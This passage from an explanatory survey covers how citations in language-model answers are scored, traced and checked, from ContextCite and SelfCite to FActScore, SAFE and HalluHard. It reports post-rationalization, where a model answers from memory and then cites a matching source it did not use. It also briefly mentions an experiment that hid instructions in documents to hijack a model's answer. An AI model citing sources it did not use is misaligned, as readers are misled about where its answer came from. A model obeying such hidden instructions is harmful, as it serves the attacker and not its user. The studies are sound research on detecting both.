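Recall is 3/4, or 75%, and precision is 4/5, or 80%.

Neither source supports all of the third statement. When no single citation supports a whole statement, Liu, Zhang and Liang count a partly supporting citation if the citations together support all of it.

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, use a different rule in ALCE, a benchmark in which software judges support. A statement's citations count only if together they support all of it. Even then, the software rejects a citation that can't support the statement alone if the other citations can support it without that one. Both rules give 80% in the Harrison example, but they can disagree:

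| Citations for one statement | Liu, Zhang and Liang | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Two pages each support a different half | 2 of 2 count | 2 of 2 count |
| One page supports everything and another supports half | 1 of 2 counts | 1 of 2 counts |
| Two pages support the first half and a third supports the second half | 3 of 3 count | 1 of 3 counts |

The last result in the right-hand column is odd. The rule rejects both of the first two pages because either could be removed without losing support, even though the statement needs one of them. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their rule overlooks partial support. When they asked people to check citations, they used a more lenient rule, which would accept every citation in the table. *ALiiCE* (2024) objects to the result in the middle row, arguing that a page supporting one part of a sentence can still be a reasonable citation. That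 objection also applies to Liu, Zhang and Liang's rule.

Scoring by sentence also gives no credit for partial support. *CiteEval* (2025) gives the example of a sentence saying that a network hub repeats everything it receives, whereas a switch can identify and direct traffic. The cited page supports the part about hubs, but nothing the system retrieved supports the part about switches. The sentence therefore scores zero for recall, and its citation scores zero for precision, even though no better citation was available. Splitting the sentence into two atomic claims would give credit for the claim about hubs.

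High citation scores don't guarantee a useful answer. Gao and colleagues found that a system could get almost perfect citation scores by returning the top search result as its answer and citing it. A precise citation can also be trivial. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which someone asks how long Gabby was in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer cites several documents for the title, which was already in the question, but none for the length of the coma, "three months".

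### Where support is hard to judge

Two sources can jointly support a claim even if neither supports any part of it alone. Suppose one page gives Harrison's date of birth and another gives the album's release date. Together they establish that he was 25 when the album came out, but a strict judge using Liu, Zhang and Liang's categories could mark each page as giving no support. The statement would then count towards recall, but neither citation would count towards precision. Gao and colleagues' rule works better here because it would accept both pages, since removing either one would leave the claim unsupported.

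Arithmetic can also depend on assumptions. Rashkin and colleagues imagine a source that gives the running times of the three *Lord of the Rings* films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a system that gives the trilogy's total as 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the source specifies the theatrical edition only for the first film. A reader has to assume that the other two times are also for theatrical editions, and has to know that these three films make up the trilogy.

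The claim "The full running time of the trilogy is 558 minutes" also goes further than the source, because it doesn't mention the theatrical edition. Leaving out a detail is harmless if the source still implies what remains, as with "in 1968", but not if the detail limited the claim. A trial that found a drug helped adults, for example, wouldn't support "the drug helps patients". Rashkin and colleagues told annotators to reject statements that omit important context or change even slight details. By that standard, the claim about the running time probably fails unless the answer names the edition.

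Liu, Zhang and Liang would require a source even for common knowledge such as "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another, and a statement that seems obvious may be wrong. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin note that the right policy depends on the audience, but they too expected a citation for every factual sentence in their study. This strict rule is easier to apply consistently, but a system that leaves trivial remarks uncited gets a lower recall score.

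Readers also use common knowledge to get from a source to a claim, as with the three films. Rashkin and colleagues asked annotators to assume nothing beyond what the text conveys, but they accept that people's cultural background and expertise will affect their judgements. A doctor might find that a passage supports a claim when a patient might not. Whether a source supports a claim therefore depends partly on the reader, which is one reason the researchers had five people judge each example.

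Finally, the source may be wrong. The document that put the 2024 Olympics on Mars fully supported a false claim. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave truth out of their definition and suggest measuring the quality of sources separately. Gao and colleagues go too far when they write that citation recall "entails a well-supported and truthful answer", because the answer is truthful only if the cited passages are.

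So an answer can be false even when a source supports it. But the source makes the answer easier to judge, because the reader can consider whether to trust a particular document with an author and a date.

### Answering from memory and citing afterwards

Wallat and colleagues use a simple example to show the difference between a source that supports an answer and a source the model used to produce it. A model gets the question "What is the capital of Germany?" and two documents. One states that the capital is Berlin, and the other praises Berlin's nightlife. The model might take the answer from the first document and cite it. It might also produce "Berlin" from parametric knowledge, then look for a document that agrees and cite the first one. The reader sees the same text either way. If the model only looks for a document containing the word "Berlin", it might cite the one about nightlife,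 which doesn't support the answer.

Wallat and colleagues call this "post-rationalization". They call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also helped to cause it.

Some systems write the answer first and then search for passages to cite. Gao and colleagues tried this with ChatGPT on ambiguous factual questions. When ChatGPT answered from memory, its answers contained 38% of the expected short answers, compared with 40% when it had passages to read. But citation recall was only 27% from memory, compared with 74% with passages. When they read the outputs, they found that ChatGPT often wrote correct text that didn't resemble any of the retrieved passages. Checking whether the cited passages support an answer would therefore catch many answers written from memory, but it would miss those that a passage happens to support.

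Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalization in Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. They took a short phrase for which the model had cited a source, such as "Emperor penguin", added it without explanation to a different document, and ran the question again. When the model repeated the phrase, it cited the altered document 12% of the time if that document was random, 57% if the model had earlier judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had earlier cited it for something else.

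The abstract reports that "up to 57%" of citations lack faithfulness, but the figure comes from one condition with planted text, so it isn't a rate for ordinary citations. The experiment suggests that the model matches words when it chooses what to cite. It doesn't show that the answers came from memory, since the model could have read the right document and then cited the wrong one. The experiment also lacked a control, which *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) adds in its replication.

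*Cited but Unused* (2026) tests more directly where an answer came from. The researchers take a value that appears in both the answer and the passages, replace it with a false one throughout the passages, and run the model again. If the model now gives the false value, it used the passages; if it repeats the original value, it relied on memory. They discard cases where it gives both values or neither, and exclude questions that already contain the value. In the four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters, 89–100% of the claims that came from memory still had a citation, so a citation is very weak evidence that the model used the source.

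A test that swaps values in a passage may classify too many claims as coming from memory. As Huang pointed out about similar experiments, a swapped name can fit badly with the rest of a passage, so a model might not use the altered text even if it relied on the original.

### Removing passages to test for use

A less intrusive test is to remove text and see whether the answer becomes less probable. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, do this in four steps:

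1. Split the supplied text into sentences.
2. Remove a random selection of them, with each sentence as likely to go as to stay.
3. Calculate the probability p that the model would give its original answer, word for word, from the text that remains.
4. Repeat with other random selections, then fit a formula that predicts p from which sentences were present.

The formula is

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_dv_d

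where vᵢ is 1 if sentence i was present and 0 if it wasn't. The weight wᵢ is the sentence's score, and b is a constant. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which suits a sum of weights better than p does because it isn't confined between 0 and 1. An answer usually depends on only a few sentences, so the fitting method pushes most weights to zero. This makes the test fairly cheap. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 random removals were enough.

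Removing one sentence at a time would be simpler, but it can miss source sentences that repeat each other. Suppose two sentences state the same fact, and the answer has a probability of 0.9 if either is present and 0.1 if both are missing. Removing one changes nothing, so both would appear irrelevant. Random removal takes out both in about a quarter of the runs. The log-odds of the answer are log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, when either sentence is present and log(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2, when both are missing, so an ordinary linear fit would give each sentence a weight of about 2.2.

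The scores can reveal misreadings that a search for support would miss. In the Stanford-led study of legal tools, Westlaw's product presented an announcement by the owner of Second Life as a court's ruling. No passage supports that claim, so a search for support would find nothing. A removal test should identify the announcement as the source of the claim, and a lawyer who read the announcement would see the mistake.

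Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that this kind of information also helps a model check its own answers. Llama 3 8B was substantially better at judging whether its answers were correct when it was given only the highest-scoring sentences instead of the whole text. In another experiment, they hid instructions in documents to hijack the model's answer. The hidden text scored as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

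The test is limited when the model can answer from its training alone. The answer then stays probable whatever the researcher removes, so every passage scores close to zero. These scores are correct if "use" means that the passage made a difference, but they don't distinguish a model that ignored the passage from one that read it and would have given the same answer without it.

### Tracing a claim through a conversation

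An agent often answers from its own earlier notes. If it summarises a search result and later relies on the summary, a checker has to trace the answer back through the summary to the original search result. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) gives the example of an airline's support agent telling a customer, "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". The agent had decided earlier that the customer was eligible, based on the customer's health reason for cancelling and on an insurance entry in the booking record, which it had found using the customer's ID.

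A method that traced the claim back only one step gave its highest score to the message just before the claim, which confirmed the cancellation but contained nothing about insurance. Tang and colleagues call this failure "provenance collapse". Their method, Tokengeist, picks up to three earlier messages that seem to have influenced the claim most. If the model wrote one of these messages, Tokengeist repeats the search from there. If a tool such as a database lookup produced it, Tokengeist continues from the model's request to that tool. The search stops at messages from the user or at the system's original instructions.

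The test covered 3,970 claims from 685 conversations, and some claims required tracing as many as 17 links. With the two best scoring methods, looking back once found an average of 18% of the original sources in the airline and retail conversations, while repeated tracing found 87%. The traced links also became more accurate by a measure that penalises wrong ones, which matters because a method tends to find more sources if it lists more messages.

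However, Tokengeist doesn't necessarily measure source use. GPT-4.1 wrote the airline and retail conversations, but much smaller open models traced them, mostly using their own attention weights. Those weights can show which messages contain the relevant information, but not what caused GPT-4.1 to write a sentence. Tang and colleagues found the same pattern when each small model traced its own replies, which is better evidence. They scored the results against reference trails that other AI models drew up and people partly checked, and they acknowledge that these trails don't record what happened inside the model. They also warn that a traced path doesn't prove that an answer is true.

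### Does a reader need to know about source use?

Support seems to be enough for checking a single claim, because a passage that states the claim is equally good evidence however the model came to write it. People often remember a fact and look up a reference afterwards, which is generally accepted if the reference supports the fact. Readers can also check support by opening the source. To test whether the model used the source, they would have to run the model many times and, for ContextCite, have access to its probabilities. Showing that the model used a passage also doesn't help if the passage doesn't support the claim, since a model can rely heavily on a passage and still misstate it.

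The argument that an answer should come from its cited sources is stronger when readers don't open every source, because they then rely on the process that produced the citations. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes the cited documents' influence on the answer as an unverified assumption. A model that works from its documents has a chance to correct an error it learned in training, but if it answers first and then looks for a source that agrees, it may find a page that repeats the error. A reader who opens that page will see that it supports the claim, but won't learn that the other search results contradicted it.

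This is a serious problem, but knowing which sources a model used would only partly solve it. The model could also take its answer from the one bad page and ignore the rest. In either case, the reader needs to see the sources that disagree.

Wallat and colleagues argue that source use matters most in fields such as law and medicine, where documents are complex and hard to check. But a model that used a complicated court judgment may still have misunderstood it.

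People who run these systems have a clearer need to know whether an answer came from the cited source. Suppose a company's chatbot has learned the refund policy in training and cites the policy document with every answer. All the citations are correct until the company changes the policy, after which the chatbot may continue to give the old one. Before the change, a test of support would find nothing wrong, but a test of whether the chatbot used the document could have revealed the problem. Worledge, Shen and colleagues give another example, of a lawyer who uses a model to draft a document. The lawyer needs support to check that the draft follows local law, and may also need to know which training documents the model's concepts came from.

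*CiteEval* partly addresses this problem for readers. It reserves the citation number zero for facts from the model's parametric knowledge, so the claim about network switches would have a zero instead of appearing to be supported by the source on hubs. But the annotator or model adds the zero where evidence is missing, without testing what caused the claim. A fact that the model remembered and then matched to a page that supports it would still have an ordinary citation.

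## How systems attach sources to their answers

A language model doesn't automatically record where a statement came from, so developers have to build the link between an answer and its sources. They have five main methods:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Goal of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing and quoting | A question and a search engine | An answer with quotations | Answers that people prefer |
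| Citing while writing | A question and numbered passages | An answer with passage numbers | None |
| Answering, then revising | A finished answer | A corrected answer and a list of evidence | None |
| Training on sentence citations | A question and a document with numbered sentences | An answer with sentence numbers | Citations like those in examples, or citations whose removal makes the answer less likely |
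| Copying by software | The location of a passage | The exact words of the passage | None |

One system can combine several of these methods. *Attribution Techniques for Mitigating Hallucinated Information in RAG Systems* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that refines the search query, selects the best passages, adds instructions to the prompt and corrects the finished answer, without retraining the model.

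### Learning to browse and quote

In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a text-only web browser. At each step the model reads the question, part of the current page and a summary of its progress, then writes one command, such as one to search Bing, follow a link or scroll. The "Quote" command saves a piece of text as a reference, but only if the browser finds that text on the current page. When browsing ends, the model writes an answer from the question and the saved quotations.

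The model first learned from about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser. People also compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, and most of these comparisons went into training a reward model, a second network that predicts which answer people will prefer. It gives each answer a score r, with

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

People should therefore prefer an answer that scores one point higher than another about 73% of the time. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one with the highest score. People preferred its answers to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time.

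WebGPT's raters judged the accuracy of its answers from the quotations, which is much easier than researching every claim. But Nakano and colleagues warn that this rewards a model for picking quotations that look convincing, even if they don't fairly represent the evidence. WebGPT also sometimes quoted unreliable pages. In one answer, it said that "you can make a wish come true by the power of thought".

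*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters that was trained in a similar way. The system sends the user's question to Google, and the model, which doesn't browse, reads the results and writes a claim, a page title and one quotation. Raters found its answers both plausible and supported by the quotation for 80% of 115 factual questions and 67% of 121 questions that asked for an explanation.

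GopherCite can also decline to answer, returning "I don't know" when the reward model scores its best answer below a threshold. When the threshold let it answer about 70% of the questions, the share of its answers that were good rose to about 90% for factual questions and 80% for explanations. Out of 100 factual questions, it would give about 63 good answers and 7 bad ones, compared with 80 and 20 if it answered all of them.

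A supported answer could still be false. On TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, raters found 59% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22% true and informative. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Having to quote a source makes such questions harder, because few pages deny that Red Bull makes people grow wings. Menick and colleagues also note that no short quotation could support the true claim that no US president was ever an AI researcher.

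### Citing numbered passages while writing

Developers can get citations from a model without training it. *LLatrieval* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual set-up, in which the prompt contains an instruction to cite, a few example answers with citations, the question and the numbered passages retrieved for it. The model then writes passage numbers into its answer. It predicts each number like any other token, and nothing ensures that the cited passage supports the sentence.

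The quality of these citations depends heavily on the search, because a model can't cite good evidence that the search didn't find. Li and colleagues tested this on a set of ambiguous factual questions by changing only how the pipeline found passages. Replacing keyword search with a neural search and a second ranking step raised citation recall from 43% to 57% and precision from 49% to 59%.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *LongCite*, tried the method on long documents, with a number in front of every sentence. GPT-4o's citations covered 220 tokens on average, or about six sentences, which leaves the reader a lot of text to search. Asking for citations also lowered GPT-4o's correctness score from 78 to 69 out of 100 and GLM-4's from 77 to 74, while Claude 3 Sonnet's hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues say the scores probably fell because the models had seen few answers in this format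 during post-training.

They then used GLM-4 to compare different orders of work. They scored citations by F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), and compared the correctness of each answer with that of an ordinary answer without citations:

| Order of work | Citation F1 | Correctness compared with an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole document and cite sentences while writing | 65 | 95% |
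| Retrieve relevant sentences, then answer from those and cite them | 79 | 79% |
| Answer from the whole document, then look through it for sentences to cite | 57 | 100% |
| Answer from the whole document, retrieve passages that match the answer, then pick sentences from them | 66 | 100% |

A model given only a few selected sentences cites them well but misses information elsewhere in the document. Adding citations after the answer is written doesn't change the answer's quality, but some of its statements may have no supporting sentence.

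### Answering first and revising afterwards

If a search finds no support for a finished answer, the system can change the answer. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, built a system that does this for text from any model:

1. PaLM, a Google language model, reads the answer and writes questions that cover the claims in it.
2. Google Search finds five pages for each question. RARR cuts them into snippets of four sentences and keeps the most relevant one.
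3. PaLM checks whether the snippet and the answer agree on the question. If they disagree, it edits the answer to match the snippet and changes as little else as possible.
4. RARR selects up to five snippets that together best cover the questions, and returns them with the revised answer.

RARR has two goals. One is attribution, the share of sentences that the evidence fully supports. The other is preservation, which is zero if the edit changes what the text was meant to do and otherwise equals

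1 − (number of character edits ÷ length of the original)

with a minimum of zero. Ten character edits to a 200-character answer give a preservation score of 0.95. Attribution alone would be easy to maximise by copying a web page and citing it. RARR improved attribution and kept much more of the original text than earlier editing systems did.

Its edits can still leave unsupported details. In one of the examples in PaLM's prompt, an answer says that during sleep the nose switches between nostrils about every 45 minutes. The snippet gives an average of about two hours, so the correction changes the number. But the corrected sentence still begins "When you sleep", and the snippet doesn't mention sleep, so the example fails a strict test of support.

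RARR changes a claim only when it finds a page that contradicts it, so a false claim may survive if no page discusses it. It also treats the pages it finds as correct, so a wrong page could turn a correct answer into a false one.

### Training a model to cite sentences

Zhang and colleagues used the last procedure in their table to produce training data. GLM-4 wrote a question and answer about each of 50,000 documents, then added sentence-level citations. The researchers discarded any answer with citations on fewer than 20% of its statements, since it had probably come from parametric knowledge. They then fine-tuned two small models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, to reproduce the answers and citations in the remaining 44,600 examples.

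The 8-billion-parameter model reached a citation F1 of 72, compared with 66 for GPT-4o, and its citations were less than half as long. Training it to cite also improved its answers. Its correctness score was 72, while the same base model trained on the same answers without citations scored 68. When Zhang and colleagues read the outputs, they found that the model without citations relied too much on the beginning of a document. They suggest that writing sentence numbers helps a model keep track of which parts of the document it has covered.

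This training teaches a model to imitate another system's citations, including its mistakes. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, instead score a citation by removing text, much as ContextCite does to find out which sentences a model used. Let C be the whole document, E the cited sentences and r the statement they are attached to. The score has two parts:

drop = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)

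hold = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

The drop is large if the model needs the cited sentences to make the statement. The hold is high if those sentences are enough on their own. When we add the two, log p(r | C) cancels out:

reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E)

Suppose the statement has a probability of 0.5 with the whole document, 0.4 with only the cited sentences and 0.05 without them. The drop is log(0.5/0.05), or about 2.3, and the hold is log(0.4/0.5), or about −0.2. The reward is their sum, about 2.1.

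SelfCite samples ten possible citations for each statement and keeps the one with the highest reward, without changing the statement. This raised the F1 of the 8-billion-parameter LongCite model from 73.8 to 77.5. Chuang and colleagues then trained the model on about 2,000 documents to prefer the improved citations to its original ones. The trained model scored 77.9 without the extra sampling and 79.1 with it.

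The improved citations tend to be slightly longer than the originals, so the training may simply teach a model to cite more text. To prevent this, Chuang and colleagues added random nearby sentences to the original citations until both versions were equally long. Without this step, training lowered F1 on one set of questions from 64.1 to 60.5 and nearly doubled the length of the citations.

The reward measures how much a model used a source, not whether the source supports the model's statement. Like ContextCite's scores, it can be high for a passage that the model misread, and it gives little guidance when the model already learned the fact in training. But F1, which measures support, rose on these tests, so the sentences that a model used must usually have supported its statements.

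### Copying the quotation with software

A model that writes a quotation token by token can change a word or invent the whole passage. GopherCite's quotations were exact only about 75% of the time after its first stage of training. Menick and colleagues prevented these errors with constrained sampling, which allows only text from the retrieved document inside a quotation. WebGPT's browser instead rejects any quotation that isn't on the page. More simply, the model can give only a location, such as sentences 302–303, and software can copy the words from there.

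Anthropic announced its Citations feature for Claude in January 2025. The feature probably works by location too, since developers can give it documents already cut into pieces to cite. Anthropic had not published the details when Chuang and colleagues tested it. On questions that require facts from several documents, 94% of its citations were relevant, but recall was only 62%, even with half credit for partial support. It also failed to split Chinese text properly, citing passages of about 800 tokens until the researchers split the text themselves.

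Of the five methods, only copying provides a strict guarantee, which is that the quoted words are in the document. The other four make supported answers more likely but don't rule out unsupported ones. Even an exact quotation may be irrelevant. When Menick and colleagues prompted the original Gopher model with a few examples and forced it to quote exactly, only 21% of its explanations were plausible and supported.

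A quotation can also mislead when taken out of context. Worledge and colleagues found an answer about the Indian constitution that quoted the sentence "Right to property is legal right but not a Fundamental Right" from an exam question that asked students whether the statement was correct.

### The trade-off between quotation and paraphrase

Quotations are easy to check, but they often make poor answers. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge and colleagues measured this trade-off in seven systems. Their 480 questions included ordinary Google searches, requests to explain something to a third-grader, questions that combine several facts, and medical questions. Thirty-one paid annotators rated the answers for fluency and usefulness and checked the citations, and the researchers timed the checking.

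GPT-4 wrote the quoted answers by joining exact quotations with a few linking words. It then rewrote each quoted answer in three versions, each looser than the last, and cited the same quotations. The other two systems were GPT-4 with citations from Google's Vertex software, and Google's Gemini chatbot with its "Double-check response" feature, as it worked in August and September 2024.

| System | How it uses sources | Words per answer | Sentences fully supported (approximate) |
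|---|---|---|---|
| Search snippets | Lists passages from the sources | 236 | 100%, by design |
| Quotation | Joins exact quotations | 57 | 90% |
| Paraphrase | Rewords the quotations and keeps all their information | 60 | 89% |
| Entailed answer | Can shorten and draw conclusions, but not add claims | 33 | 85% |
| Free answer | Can add claims without sources | 38 | 76% |
| GPT-4 with Vertex | Answers from memory, then looks for sources | 34 | 43% |
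| Gemini | Cites some sources that it finds after answering | 48 | 15% |

The study's headline figures come from GPT-4 with Vertex. Its usefulness was over 200% higher than that of search snippets, and the share of fully supported sentences was less than half as high. Its cited sentences took up to three times as long to check as quoted ones. (Annotators rated usefulness from 1 to 3, so an average rating can't rise by more than 200%. The figure presumably refers to something else, such as the share of answers with the top rating.)

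Paraphrase explains only part of the fall in support. Rewording the quotations lowered support by only about one percentage point, though it made sentences over 40% slower to check. Entailed answers were clearly more useful than paraphrases, and 85% of their sentences were still fully supported. Support fell most, from 76% to 43%, between the free answers, which GPT-4 based on quotations, and the answers it wrote from memory before Vertex looked for sources. Choosing the evidence before writing seems to matter more for support than keeping its exact words.

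The systems also failed in different ways. Of Gemini's unsupported sentences, 84% had no citation at all, which a reader can see at once. In the paraphrased and entailed answers, most unsupported sentences had a citation that supported only part of the sentence, and a reader would have to open the source to notice.

Quotation did worst when the answer had to go beyond the sources' words. When the question was whether the directors of two films came from the same country, the quoted answer described an Argentine director and a British one but did not include a "no". A quoted answer about the Episcopal Church, meant for a third-grader, included the words "synodical" and "bicameral". Worledge and colleagues therefore recommend quotation for tasks such as helping lawyers find passages in legal documents, and paraphrased or entailed answers for tasks such as simplifying medical records, where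 an expert should still check the result.

Later work has eased part of the trade-off. The SelfCite models answer in their own words, and training them to cite better barely changed how correct their answers were. Claude's Citations feature did slightly better, with an F1 of 81.3. But support remains a problem on harder questions. In the 2026 HALLUHARD test, the best system had a hallucination rate of about 30%.

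There is less reason to think that checking has become faster. GPT-4o judged the citations in the SelfCite tests, so the scores don't measure how long a person would take to check them. Paraphrases took over 40% longer to check than quotations even though both were almost equally well supported, which suggests that better citations alone won't remove the delay. Shorter citations might reduce it, and SelfCite's averaged about 95 tokens, compared with 220 for GPT-4o's. But a reader would still have to decide whether the reworded claim means the same as the source.

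## How software checks answers

Even a short quotation takes a reader time to check, so researchers have built software to do some of the checking. One approach runs the same question through a model several times and measures how much the answers disagree, which requires no source. The other splits an answer into claims, searches for evidence and checks whether it supports each claim.

### Measuring disagreement

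A model that is guessing will often give a different answer the next time. For example, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets may say "KRAS G12C", the correct answer, on one run and "KRAS G12D" on the next. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) call wrong answers confabulations when they are arbitrary, meaning that they depend on the random choices the system makes when it picks tokens.

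Comparing the wording of the answers wouldn't work, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. The method therefore compares meanings:

1. Ask the question ten times.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. GPT-3.5 makes that judgement.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and scale the totals so that they sum to 1.
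4. Calculate the semantic entropy:

SE = −Σ P(c) × ln P(c)

Here P(c) is the probability of group c, and the sum runs over all the groups. A simpler version uses the share of the ten answers that fall in the group as P(c), and it works about as well. If six of the ten answers are G12C and four are G12D, the semantic entropy is −(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4), or about 0.67. The entropy is 0 if all ten answers mean the same thing and ln 10, or about 2.3, if they all mean different things.

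The score applies to the question rather than to any one answer, so a user who got G12C and a user who got G12D would both see 0.67. It is therefore more useful for deciding when a system should abstain or run a search than for identifying the wrong answer.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six open models and five question sets, including trivia, biomedicine and school mathematics. The average AUROC was 0.79, so a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one 79% of the time. Entropy calculated from the wording alone scored 0.69. Asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.70, and a classifier that looked for signs of ignorance in the model's hidden state scored 0.69.

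Some false alarms come from how the method groups answers. For a question about when BSkyB launched its digital service, one answer was "1998" and others were "1 October 1998". The full date implies the year, but not the reverse, so the method put them in separate groups and wrongly predicted a confabulation.

Long answers need an extra step. If a model writes a person's biography twice, the two versions may seem to disagree only because one starts with family and the other with career. The researchers therefore split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measured the entropy of new answers to those questions. This worked better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

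The method can't detect an error that the model makes every time. If a model has learned from its training text that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, it may give that answer all ten times, and the entropy will be zero. Farquhar and colleagues exclude such errors from their definition of confabulation and say that low entropy doesn't guarantee a true answer. Repeated errors aren't rare. In the SimpleQA case study by Kalai and colleagues, a consistency check that compares only two answers left Gemini 3 Pro with about 9% wrong answers. In each of those cases, the model had judged that its two answers matched. The method would also miss an error if the model misread a document the same way each time.

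### Splitting an answer into claims

Catching a repeated error takes evidence from outside the model. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced the approach that most later checkers follow. They split an answer into atomic claims and calculate

FActScore = claims that a chosen source supports ÷ all claims in the answer

A model's score is the average over its answers, excluding abstentions. Scoring whole sentences would be too coarse, because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 claims on average, and about 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims.

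Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and paid annotators to compare the claims with Wikipedia. On average, Wikipedia supported 42.5% of the claims in InstructGPT's biographies, 58.3% in ChatGPT's and 71.5% in those from Perplexity, which could search the web. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure. Biographies averaged 26 to 41 claims, depending on the system, and each cost about $4 to check, so the researchers also built an automatic version. One model splits the biography into claims, a search finds related passages in Wikipedia, and another model uses the passages to label each claim true or false.

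Software needs the passages to check answers accurately. When ChatGPT judged InstructGPT's claims from memory, it gave them a score of 82%, nearly double the 42.5% from human annotators. When it had the passages, it gave them 48%.

Min and colleagues report that their automatic score has an error rate below 2%. This error rate is the difference between the automatic score and the human score for a whole system, so mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a source supports 60 of 100 claims, and a checker wrongly rejects 10 of those and wrongly accepts 10 others. Its score is still 60%, so its error rate is zero even though it misjudged 20 claims. In the study, ChatGPT was better than a smaller model at judging single claims, but its totals were sometimes further off because most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported claims.

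The figure also depends on choosing the best version of the checker for each system. The version that came within 1.4 points for InstructGPT and ChatGPT scored Perplexity 9.9 points too low. Both recommended versions ranked the three systems correctly, so they seem adequate for comparing models, which is much easier than telling a reader which sentence is wrong.

FActScore measures whether a source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. Perplexity generated a claim that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charities, which counted as unsupported because his Wikipedia page doesn't mention it, though it may well be true. Annotators also rejected a claim that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul*. Wikipedia's page on the newspaper supports that claim, but its page on Arbore doesn't.

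An answer can also score well by leaving things out, because the score is based only on the claims the answer contains. In one example, a biography of Mary I of England says that she lost her place in the line of succession but never explains how she regained it.

### Checking claims against search results

Wikipedia doesn't cover most of what people ask about, so Wei and colleagues (2024) built SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which checks answers using Google Search. A language model splits the answer into claims, rewrites each one to make sense alone (replacing "he" with a name, for instance) and drops any that aren't relevant to the question. It then runs five searches for each remaining claim, using the earlier results to write the next query. Finally, it decides whether the results support the claim.

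According to *MAD-Fact* (2025), SAFE agreed with paid crowd workers on 72% of claims and was right in 76 of 100 sampled disagreements. If that sample is typical, SAFE was wrong on about 7% of all claims and the crowd workers on at least 21%, not counting claims that both got wrong. This is good evidence that software can do better than hurried annotators, but not that it can match careful experts.

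SAFE's relevance step can distort the score. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) cites an objection by Song and colleagues (2024) that SAFE discards many claims it could have checked. If a discarded claim is false, it doesn't lower the answer's score. Song and colleagues' checker, VeriScore, instead tries to extract only checkable claims.

Fan and colleagues point out a more basic weakness in SAFE, which is that it judges claims from search snippets, the few lines that a search engine displays for each page. If the evidence is in a table, a footnote or a later section, SAFE may call a true claim unsupported. It may also accept a false claim because an ambiguous snippet seems to support it. A snippet about SimpleQA, for example, might leave out the rule that its answers must not change over time. Snippets are usually enough for facts that an encyclopedia states in one sentence,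 but they work less well for technical details, where a reader most needs help.

Several later checkers try to fix this or to reduce the cost. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), FaStFact reads larger pieces of documents and skips the search for claims that it already judges with enough confidence. FIRE also searches only when its confidence is low. Skipping searches saves money, but it brings back the problem of repeated errors, because a checker won't look up a popular misconception that it confidently judges to be true.

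### HalluHard

Fan and colleagues built a checker that reads the cited sources themselves and used it for HalluHard, a test they published in February 2026. The test has 950 opening questions, with 250 each in law, research and medicine and 200 in coding. Most of the legal questions come from Magesh and colleagues' study of legal research tools. Half of the research questions are based on papers with more than 1,000 citations and half on papers with 5 to 30. Another model plays the user and asks a follow-up question after each of the first two answers.

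In law, research and medicine, the checker works in four steps:

1. Extract claims that come with a reference. The researchers sample five from each answer.
2. Search for the cited source, in up to five rounds. A model decides after each round whether the evidence is sufficient and, if not, writes a better query.
3. Open the most promising results, usually up to two web pages and one PDF per round, and select the most relevant passages, about 1,500 words at most.
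4. Decide whether the cited work exists and fully supports the claim. If the passages don't settle the matter, a model with its own web search takes over.

To test the checker, two postgraduates judged the claims in ten answers to research questions. The table shows how often each checker agreed with their joint verdicts, and how often the two people agreed with each other:

| | Does the source exist? | Does it support the claim? |
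|---|---|---|
| The two people | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's checker | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| An OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE | 94.0% | 81.8% |

All three programs were about as good as a person at telling whether a source exists. Judging a source's content was harder, and reading the full text seems to have helped. However, the sample had only about 120 claims, so the checker's six-point lead over SAFE amounts to six or seven claims. Research questions are also where access to PDFs should matter most. The checker costs about a third as much as the OpenAI model.

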